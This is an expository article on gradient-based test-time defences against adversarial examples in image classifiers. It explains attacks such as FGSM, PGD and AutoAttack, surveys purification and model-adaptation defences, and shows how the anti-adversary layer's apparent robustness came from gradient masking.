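# Gradient-based test-time defences against adversarial examples and their dependence on differentiability

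## Adversarial attacks, input gradients and defence at test time

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. Typically it is a photograph that a neural network mislabels after many pixels have been changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known about the problem for more than a decade but have not solved it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still consider neural networks far less robust than human vision.

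The defences with the best record change the classifier's training. Test-time defences instead act when the classifier receives an input, often by altering it before classification. Some compute the alteration from the gradient of the classifier they protect, which most attacks also use. These defences therefore need the gradient to exist, to be available to the defender, and to point in a useful direction.

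### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers, and returns $K$ scores called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The largest logit decides the label. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

People usually read $p_i$ as the classifier's confidence in class $i$. Cross-entropy loss then measures how badly the output fits a given label $y$:

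$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The loss is close to zero when nearly all the probability sits on $y$, and it grows without bound as $p_y$ approaches zero.

During training, a developer differentiates this loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. The input gradient, $\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y)$, is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It has one number per pixel or feature, and together these numbers give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in neural networks, computes it in one forward and one backward pass. Attackers and defenders can also differentiate a single logit, or the margin between two logits.

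Written out, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

Every term shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in $y$. When $p_y$ is very close to one, the computer rounds the whole expression to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided all its logits by a constant, up to 1,000. This cannot change any label, so the classifier remained just as vulnerable to attack. With the original logits, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and a gradient attack failed. After the division, the same attack worked far better.

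### How much the attacker may change

Two ways of measuring the perturbation $\delta$ dominate the literature. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 values. Researchers scale these values to run from 0 to 1, and image files store each one in 256 levels, so an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels. This is the standard setting on CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, sets this limit along with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 for the same images and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet,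 a collection of larger photographs. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow different attacks. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit, while an $\ell_2$ attacker can change a single value by 0.5.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is unrealistically generous to the attacker, because even simple detectors then spot the altered images almost perfectly. The limit remains standard, mainly because nearly every published defence reports a figure for it.

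Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Ideally, it would count only inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing that exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed on some of those inputs.

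### One signed step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the input gradient of the loss $L$ for the correct label, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes each input value by the maximum allowed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the corresponding sign.

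For example, a two-feature linear classifier with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias 0 has margin $m(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$. It assigns class A when the margin is positive and class B when it is negative. The input $(0.3, 0.4)$ has margin $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the classifier assigns it to A. The gradient of the margin is $(2, -1)$ everywhere, so an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 lowers the margin by reducing the first feature by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1. The new input $(0.2, 0.5)$ has margin $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, and the label changes to B.

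Cross-entropy leads to the same step because its gradient has the same signs. If the logits are $m$ for A and 0 for B, the confidence in A at the starting point is about 0.55, and the gradient of the loss for label A is $-(1 - 0.55)\,(2, -1)$, or roughly $(-0.90, 0.45)$.

The margin fell by 0.3, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1 \times (2 + 1)$. For a linear classifier, no permitted change lowers the margin more. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this drop grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each pixel stays the same. If there are $n$ weights with average size $|w|$, the drop is $\varepsilon n |w|$, or $3{,}072\,\varepsilon |w|$ for an input with 3,072 values.

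Neural networks are not linear, and the gradient at the starting image becomes a poorer guide as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original and to between 0 and 1. The "descent" in the method's name refers to the negative loss, since the attacker increases the loss itself. Attackers often start from a random point inside the range and may repeat the run from several such points.

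In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) show how much the extra steps matter. They trained one wide network design on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version, changing each input value by at most eight levels.

| Training images | Accuracy, unaltered images | After one signed step | After 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
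| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row is a warning. That network classified one-step adversarial examples better than clean photographs, and PGD defeated it on every image.

PGD can fail because of a bad step size or a vanishing loss gradient, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to address both problems. It needs no tuning and runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size; one maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's scores instead of gradients and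 makes up to 5,000 queries per image. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. It became the standard test for classifiers that stay fixed after training. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, caution that it was never meant for defences that run an optimisation at test time, and RobustBench's rules exclude such defences from the leaderboard.

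### Adversarial training, the main alternative

The last row of the table shows adversarial training, which any test-time defence has to compete with or build on. Mądry and colleagues framed it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each training image, PGD searches for a damaging $\delta$. The developer then updates the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the damaged image. The original CIFAR-10 recipe used seven PGD steps per image. A current recipe, from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), uses ten steps of 2/255 and adds up to 50 million synthetic images. The paper's best network reaches 95.13% accuracy on clean images and 72.03% under AutoAttack.

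On the RobustBench leaderboard for the 8/255 case, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack, and the top entry, also adversarially trained, scores 73.71%. Progress has been slow, and robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found the robust models 7.6 points less accurate on clean images on average. Running PGD throughout training also takes a lot of computation. These drawbacks make a defence that can be attached to a finished classifier appealing.

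### Which classifiers have a usable gradient

A function is differentiable at a point if it has a well-defined slope there. The linear classifier above is differentiable everywhere. Most image networks are not, because they contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0, t)$. A ReLU has slope 0 when $t$ is negative, slope 1 when $t$ is positive, and no single slope at zero, where it has a kink. If a network's only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, its logits are made of flat pieces joined along creases. Such a network is differentiable almost everywhere because the creases take up no volume, and Mądry and colleagues reason that in practice a computation never lands on a crease.

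Within a single linear region, such a network behaves exactly like the linear example, but the regions are small. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its one-step adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The gradient at the starting point therefore only approximates the effect of a single step, whether the step is an attack or a repair.

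Suppose a decision tree assigns class A whenever the first feature exceeds 0.25, and class B otherwise. The input $(0.3, 0.4)$ falls in A. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 gives B, so an adversarial example exists within the same limit as before. But the tree's output is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the threshold, where it does not exist. The tree is therefore differentiable almost everywhere, like the ReLU network, but this is not enough for a gradient method to work. The gradient must also be nonzero and predict how the output changes a short distance away.

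Gradient masking occurs when a model's input gradients are zero, noisy or misleading, but small changes to the input can still fool it. It makes gradient attacks fail without making the model robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many defences that had looked strong relied on it.

### What the attacker and the defender can see

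Someone with white-box access to a differentiable network, meaning access to its weights, can compute its input gradient directly. Someone who sees only the network's scores can use them to compute a zeroth-order estimate of the gradient. In the linear example, raising the first feature from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the margin from 0.20 to 0.22, and dividing the difference by 0.01 recovers the first weight, 2. One more query recovers the second weight. Estimating one gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, though there are approximations that need fewer.

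If the model returns only labels, those small nudges reveal nothing, since the answer is A each time. Even a smooth network then looks piecewise constant from outside. An attacker can still use RayS, which searches with predicted labels alone and which Croce and colleagues used in their 2022 tests. Another option is to train a similar network, attack that, and reuse the resulting examples. Mądry and colleagues tested this with independently trained copies of their wide network. PGD examples made on one copy cut the other's accuracy to 0.0% when both had ordinary training, and to 64.2% when both were adversarially trained.

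A defender that trained its own network has the weights, but one that rents a classifier through an interface may get only scores or labels, even if an attacker has obtained the weights. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) consider attackers without the weights the more realistic threat, because commercial services disclose little about their models. The 2022 tests instead gave the attacker full access, including knowledge of the defence. This is the safer assumption when judging a claim of robustness, because secret details can leak without the defender noticing.

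### Running the attack backwards

A defender may be able to use the gradient to undo a gradient-based attack. For the attacked input $(0.2, 0.5)$, a signed step of 0.1 that raises the margin adds 0.1 to the first feature and subtracts 0.1 from the second. This restores the original input, $(0.3, 0.4)$, with its margin of 0.2 and its correct label. Alfarra and colleagues built their defence on this reversal, perturbing each input in the direction opposite to an attack before the network classifies it.

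The repair worked here because the step was aimed at the true class, A, which a real defender does not know. The obvious substitute is the pseudo-label, the class that the base classifier predicts, but at $(0.2, 0.5)$ that is B, the attacker's choice. Gradient-based defences differ largely in how they compensate for not knowing the true class.

These defences are all limited by their dependence on the gradient. For the decision tree above, the gradient is zero, so a signed step has length zero and the defence returns the input unchanged. Where the gradient is misleading, the defence may move the input in the wrong direction. An attacker is less constrained, because they can read the tree's threshold or try a few values, and they need only one change that works. The defender must choose a change for every input without knowing whether it has been attacked.

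## Finding out whose gradient a defence uses

Croce and colleagues divide defences that optimise at test time into two kinds. Input purification alters the input before an unchanged classifier receives it. Model adaptation alters the classifier's parameters, internal state or activations while it processes the input. Of the nine defences they tested in 2022, seven purify inputs and two adapt the model.

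This division groups defences by what they change, but anyone adding one to a particular classifier also needs to know what that classifier must supply. Among the seven purifiers, for example, SOAP needs the classifier's derivative with respect to every pixel, while ADP needs only its predictions. The newer division in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the same drawback. It counts a defence as training-free if it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whether the defence backpropagates through the whole network or never computes a gradient.

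A gradient-based defence picks a quantity $v$ to adjust and an objective $J$ to lower, and then repeats some version of

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\nabla_v J(v)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To classify the defence, ask what $J$ measures, what $v$ is, and which parts of the base classifier lie between the two. The last question matters because of the chain rule. Suppose $v$ is the input $x$ and $J(x) = D(h(x))$, where $h$ stands for some layers of the classifier and $D$ for an extra network attached to them. Then

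$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h D$$

The first factor belongs to the classifier. If it is zero, the product is zero, however smooth $D$ may be.

### The classifier's own output

The simplest option is to compute $J$ from the classifier's logits or embedding (the vector of features it produces for an input) and adjust the input. The anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues does this. Hedge Defense and CODIP also use this approach: Hedge Defense lowers the classifier's confidence, and CODIP moves the input towards each class in turn. The counterattacks for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, use it to push an image away from its own embedding.

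SOAP, the defence in Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, uses an objective that requires no label. Its label-consistency version makes two altered copies of the image, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$, and measures how far apart their logits are:

$$J(x) = \big\| f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x)) \big\|_2^2$$

A cropped or mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a classifier's outputs for the two versions should agree. Shi and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations increase the loss $J$ on self-supervised objectives like this one. SOAP therefore runs PGD in reverse, changing the input to lower $J$ within a perturbation limit.

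For the linear classifier with margin $2x_1 - x_2$, let $a_1$ leave the input unchanged and let $a_2$ swap its two features. The two copies have margins $2x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_2 - x_1$, and the squared difference between them is $J = 9(x_1 - x_2)^2$. At the attacked input $(0.2, 0.5)$, $J$ is 0.81 and its gradient is $(-5.4, 5.4)$. One signed step of 0.1 against that gradient recovers the original input, $(0.3, 0.4)$, without a label.

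However, the same step would also move a genuine member of class B at $(0.2, 0.5)$ into class A. The copies agree perfectly only where $x_1 = x_2$. The margin there equals $x_1$, so the objective moves every input with positive features towards A. Consistency is a useful guide only if the classifier gives consistent outputs on clean inputs of every class. To achieve this, SOAP trains the classifier on the sum of its usual loss and a multiple of $J$. A developer therefore cannot add SOAP to a finished classifier, even though the repair happens at test time.

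The defender also doesn't know how large the attacker's perturbation was, so SOAP tries several limits for each image and keeps the smallest one that minimises $J$. In the version Croce and colleagues examined, this took five steps for each of eleven limits, with two copies per step, or 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification.

### A second network attached to the classifier

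Instead of retraining the classifier, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, attached a small network to it. This network has two layers, takes the classifier's features from just before the logits, and turns them into a vector $z$. They trained it on clean images with a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of one image give similar vectors and different images give dissimilar ones:

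$$J(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}\right]$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are copies of $x$, the sum also includes copies of other images, and $\tau$ is a constant. Attacks on the classifier raised this loss even though they did not target it. The defence adds a little random noise to the image and then lowers the loss with gradient steps, typically 40, within a fixed limit.

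The repair of one image thus depends on which other images it is compared with. Croce and colleagues found that the released code compares it with the other images in the batch, which may themselves be under attack.

AID-Purifier, from Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, attaches a discriminator instead. It reads the activations of a lower and a higher layer of the frozen classifier and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. The defence changes the input to lower that estimate:

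$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(x - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(h_{\text{low}}(x), h_{\text{high}}(x))\big)\Big)$$

Hwang and colleagues trained their discriminator on intermediate images as well as clean images and full-strength attacks, because without them it might have no useful gradient between the two extremes. They computed a PGD perturbation for each training image, enlarged it, added a random fraction of it to the image, and trained the discriminator to output that fraction. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. In their own tests, the benefit depended heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose only from 0.00% to 1.35% for an ordinarily trained network and from 51.64% to 52.65% for a PGD-trained one. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it rose from 0.01% to 29.10% for ordinary training and from 22.63% to 49.85% for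 PGD training.

In both methods the image reaches the extra network only through the classifier's layers, so the defender must be able to read the activations and backpropagate through every layer below them. AID-Purifier also needs the classifier's input gradient beforehand, to make the PGD examples for its discriminator.

### A separate model of what images look like

Other purifiers take their direction from the data. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of natural images, its score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, points towards more probable images. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, used a network $s$ that approximates the score. Its training consists of removing noise: given a clean image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, written $\tilde{x}$, the network learns to make $\tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s(\tilde{x})$ close to the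 clean image. Their defence, ADP, then applies

$$x_0 = x + \xi, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1})$$

where $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Its standard deviation is 0.25, about eight times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so it swamps the attacker's changes. ADP repeats the process ten times and averages the classifier's softmax outputs.

Here the defender does not differentiate anything at test time, because the score network outputs the gradient directly. The base classifier only has to classify the finished images and plays no part in training the score network.

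DiffPure follows the same plan with a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into images by removing the noise gradually. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, first mix the input $x_a$ with noise,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\xi$$

and then run the model's denoising process back to time zero, guided at each moment by the learned score. A larger $t^*$ means more noise and a smaller $\alpha$. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows. Too much noise also erases what identifies the class, so the best $t^*$ is usually small. The purified image then goes to an ordinary classifier, and the method assumes nothing about that classifier's form.

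A defence can adjust something other than the image. Defense-GAN, an earlier purifier, searches for an input $z$ to an image generator $G$ that minimises $\|G(z) - x_a\|_2$, then classifies $G(z)$. This search uses gradients of the generator but not of the classifier.

Some methods combine sources. COUP, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, replaces the diffusion model's score with

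$$s(x,t) + \lambda\,\nabla_x \log \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

The added term keeps the image away from the classifier's decision boundary during denoising, since denoising alone can move an image across it. If the classifier's gradient is zero, the added term is also zero and the defence relies on the diffusion model alone.

### Parameters, activations and prompts

A defence can also differentiate the classifier with respect to something inside it. Dent, from Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, minimises the entropy of the classifier's prediction,

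$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. It adjusts the scale and shift parameters of the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise a network's activations, and resets them after each batch of inputs. Wang and colleagues require only differentiable parameters and predictions in the form of probabilities.

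Dent also alters the input, although Croce and colleagues list it only under model adaptation. A Gaussian filter blurs each image before it enters the network, and Dent sets the amount of blur by gradient descent on the same entropy. Because the filter comes before the first layer, Dent needs derivatives through the entire classifier, back to its input. Without the filter, it would need them only back to the earliest layer it adjusts.

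Closed-loop control, one of the nine defences in the 2022 tests, adds an offset to each layer's activations. It chooses the offsets by gradient descent to bring the activations closer to a low-dimensional summary of normal ones.

R-TPT adjusts text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, create many altered views of the image, select a set $B$ of views with low-entropy predictions, and tune the text prompt to minimise

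$$J = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} H(p^b)$$

An earlier method, TPT, minimised the entropy of the average prediction instead. That entropy equals $J$ plus a penalty for disagreement among the views. When one view is the attacked original, the penalty can pull the others towards its wrong answer. R-TPT drops the penalty and then averages the predictions, giving more weight to views whose embeddings resemble those of their nearest neighbours.

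R-TPT's prompt gradient runs through CLIP's text encoder and the comparison of embeddings, but not through the image encoder. A defender could therefore use R-TPT with an image encoder that returns embeddings but not gradients.

However, most of R-TPT's measured benefit came from the views. Over eight datasets, CLIP alone averaged 2.4% robust accuracy, a plain ensemble of views 41.3%, and R-TPT 45.8%. Prompt tuning and weighting together account for the last 4.5 points. Sheng and colleagues computed their attacks on CLIP without the defence, so these figures apply to an attacker who doesn't know about it.

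### Defences without a gradient

The plain ensemble belongs to a family that needs no derivative. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, averaged the classifier's scores over the original image and $M$ fixed crops and flips:

$$\bar{f}(x) = \frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{j=0}^{M} f(t_j(x))$$

Applying crops and flips at test time raised the accuracy of seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers under AutoAttack by 2.04 points on average, with almost no change on clean images. The reported gain uses the best choice of crops and flips for each classifier, so it may be slightly too high. The test was sound because the transformations were deterministic and differentiable, which let AutoAttack attack the whole defended model.

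*Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (2021) replaces the average with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that takes the logits of randomly altered copies of the input and returns a label. The defender still needs only the network's outputs, but the trees make the defended model non-differentiable. A failed gradient attack on it is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

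For CLIP, the evidence on averaging is mixed. *ATAC* (2025) found that the method of Pérez and colleagues gave limited gains and concluded that altered copies alone are probably not enough. *AGC* (2026) reports that an ensemble using only the strongest selected alteration beat earlier defences. The choice of alteration may explain much of the difference. The full AGC defence moves the image's embedding in the direction indicated by the best alteration, so it needs access to embeddings.

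Some gradient-free methods need even deeper access. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) run the classifier once to get a pseudo-label, then run it again with most of the neurons that matter little to that class switched off. They rank the neurons beforehand, for example by switching each one off in turn and recording how far the class's logit falls. They never differentiate the classifier at test time, but they must read and overwrite its activations.

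### Replacing the classifier with a decision tree

A decision tree shows how these groups differ. Its output is piecewise constant, so SOAP has no gradient to follow. The tree has no layers for Mao and colleagues' network or AID-Purifier to attach to, and no batch-normalisation layers for Dent to use. The probabilities stored in its leaves are differentiable parameters, but lowering a leaf's entropy only raises the probability of the class that is already most probable there, so the label stays the same.

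ADP, DiffPure and averaging over altered copies still run when the classifier is a tree. ADP averages probabilities, but it could take a majority vote if the tree returned only labels. These defences help only if any generative model they use suits the data and the tree classifies purified or altered inputs well.

A defender could also use another classifier's gradient. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, use a surrogate network's gradient to protect images before their owners publish them, without access to the model that will later classify them. Although this is not a test-time defence, one classifier supplies the gradient and another decides the label. The protection transfers only to the extent that the two models are vulnerable in the same directions, and a defender would have to check this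 if the second model were a decision tree.

| Source of the gradient | Examples | What the defence adjusts | What the base classifier must provide | Works with a decision tree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's logits or embedding | SOAP, anti-adversary layer | Input | First derivatives with respect to the input | No |
| Extra network attached to the classifier | Contrastive reversal, AID-Purifier | Input | Activations and their first derivatives with respect to the input | No |
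| Separate generative model | ADP, DiffPure | Input | Outputs only | Yes |
| Classifier, with respect to internal quantities | Dent, R-TPT | Parameters or prompts; Dent also blurs the input | Probabilities and first derivatives with respect to whatever the defence adjusts | No |
| None; combines outputs | Averaging over crops and flips | Nothing in the classifier | Outputs only | Yes |
| None; edits internal values | Neuron masking, AGC | Activations or embeddings | Access to those values | No |

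## Raising or lowering the classifier's confidence

Only two of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested in 2022, the anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense, need no extra network and no special training. A developer can add either to any classifier whose input gradient is available. Both change the input with signed gradient steps on the cross-entropy. The anti-adversary layer raises the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts, while Hedge Defense is designed to lower its confidence in every label at once.

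### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra and colleagues define the defended model $g$ in terms of the base classifier $f$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

$$\gamma^{0} = 0, \qquad \gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma}\,\mathrm{CE}(x+\gamma^{k},\hat{y})\big) \quad \text{for } k = 0,\dots,K-1$$

$$g(x) = f(x+\gamma^{K})$$

The first line sets the pseudo-label, which stays fixed throughout. The second starts from the unaltered input and takes $K$ steps. Each step moves every input value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss for the pseudo-label, which makes the classifier more confident in it. The last line classifies the altered input and returns the result.

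The usual settings are two steps of size 0.15. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The first forward pass also supplies the pseudo-label, and the final classification needs one more forward pass. $K$ steps therefore take $K+1$ forward and $K$ backward passes, or three and two at the usual settings. Croce and colleagues measured an inference time eight times that of the base classifier, using released code that makes one unnecessary forward pass.

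The algorithm has no projection, so two of these steps can change a pixel value by 0.3, or about 76 on the 0–255 scale, while the attacker may change it by at most 8.

In the linear example, where the margin is $2x_1 - x_2$ and a positive margin means class A, each step of 0.15 changes the margin by $0.15 \times (2+1) = 0.45$:

| Input | Margin before | After two steps | Margin after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
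| Clean, (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.1 | A |
| Attacked, (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | (−0.1, 0.8) | −1.0 | B |

The layer helps the clean input by moving it much further from the decision boundary. On the attacked input, it raises the confidence in the wrong label from 0.52 to 0.73. A real pixel value cannot fall below 0, but clipping it there would only change the final margin to −0.8.

### Why the label usually stays the same

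For a two-class linear classifier with weights $w$, every step increases the lead of the predicted class by $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute weights. After $K$ steps the margin is

$$m(x+\gamma^K) = m(x) + \mathrm{sign}\big(m(x)\big)\,K\alpha\sum_i |w_i|$$

which has the same sign as $m(x)$. The layer therefore cannot change a label, whether right or wrong.

A similar argument covers nonlinear classifiers if the layer finds the allowed change with the lowest loss. Leaving the input unchanged is allowed, so the loss cannot rise and the confidence in the pseudo-label cannot fall. With two classes, the pseudo-label started with at least half the probability, so it remains the most probable class.

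With more than two classes, lowering the loss for the pseudo-label does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same. If the probabilities go from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the loss for the first class falls, but the prediction switches to the second class. The pseudo-label is certain to remain the prediction once its confidence exceeds one half, which exact minimisation without a limit on the change would normally achieve.

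The real layer takes a few long steps, which can overshoot on a nonlinear model. Suppose a classifier has a single feature and the margin for class A is $0.05 - |x - 0.5|$, so A occupies a narrow band around 0.5. At $x = 0.46$ the margin is 0.01 and the gradient points upwards. A step of 0.03 reaches 0.49 and raises the margin to 0.04, but a step of 0.15 reaches 0.61, where the margin is −0.06 and the label is B. A second step of 0.15 would return to 0.46, so the predicted label would depend on whether the number of steps was odd or even.

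Alfarra and colleagues' clean accuracies suggest that such changes happen but are uncommon. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a form of adversarial training, scores 88.25% on clean images. One step of 10/255 left this accuracy unchanged, and one step of 0.15 lowered it to 88.10%. The largest drop they report at the usual settings was on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where another network's accuracy fell from 59.37% to 58.42%. Croce and colleagues also observed a few label changes, which disappeared with smaller steps. They attributed these changes to numerical inaccuracy.

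If the base classifier and the defended model always agree on the label, they have the same adversarial examples. Alfarra and colleagues accept that any change that fools the base classifier also fools the defended model. This implies that the base classifier's robust accuracy is an upper bound on the defended model's, because the defended model fails wherever the base classifier does and may fail elsewhere too. They instead conclude that it is a lower bound.

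### Higher scores under attack, with the same labels

The original measurements look very different. Alfarra and colleagues added the layer to five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points. The AWP network went from 60.53% to 79.21%. Croce and colleagues then attacked the same kind of AWP network in two ways that make no use of the defended model's scores:

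| Attack | What the attack uses | Base classifier | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, run by Alfarra and colleagues | Gradients and scores | 60.53% | 79.21% |
| RayS, 10,000 queries, run by Croce and colleagues | Predicted labels | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Gradient attack on the base classifier, reused on the defended model, run by Croce and colleagues | The base classifier's gradients | 63.7% | 63.7% |

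RayS is a weaker attack than AutoAttack on the base classifier, so 66.6% is not the best estimate of the defended model's robust accuracy. The important result is that the layer did not change accuracy under RayS. The examples that reduced the base classifier's accuracy to 60.53% should also fool the defended model wherever the two models agree on the label, so the defended model's true robust accuracy should be about 60.53% or lower.

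Alfarra and colleagues had already tried label-only attacks on 100 images. One attack left accuracy at 86.0% both with and without the layer, just below the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that this attack was set up wrongly or stopped too early, because RayS lowered accuracy much more.

The layer defeats AutoAttack by making the scores uninformative. For a linear classifier, changing every value by 0.3 moves the margin 9.6 times as far as the attacker's change of 8/255. If the attacker can shift the margin by 2, the layer adds about 19, and the confidence in the predicted class becomes roughly 0.999999995, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. An attacker who makes small changes to the image will therefore see the same confidence all the way to the decision boundary.

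Larger or repeated steps flatten the scores further, which also explains why they seemed to help. On the AWP network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 68.57% with one step of 10/255, 74.47% with one step of 0.15 and 79.21% with two steps of 0.15. Alfarra and colleagues took this as evidence that a better optimiser gives more robustness, but the label-only test showed no added robustness even at the largest of these settings.

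### The case for defending against query attackers

Alfarra and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism in the original paper. They consider attackers without access to the weights more realistic, and they suggest using accuracy under query attacks to choose between two classifiers that are equally robust in the worst case.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a score-based query attack as one that uses the classifier's scores to lower the margin of the correct class step by step until it becomes negative or the permitted queries run out. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that such attacks can succeed within dozens of queries.

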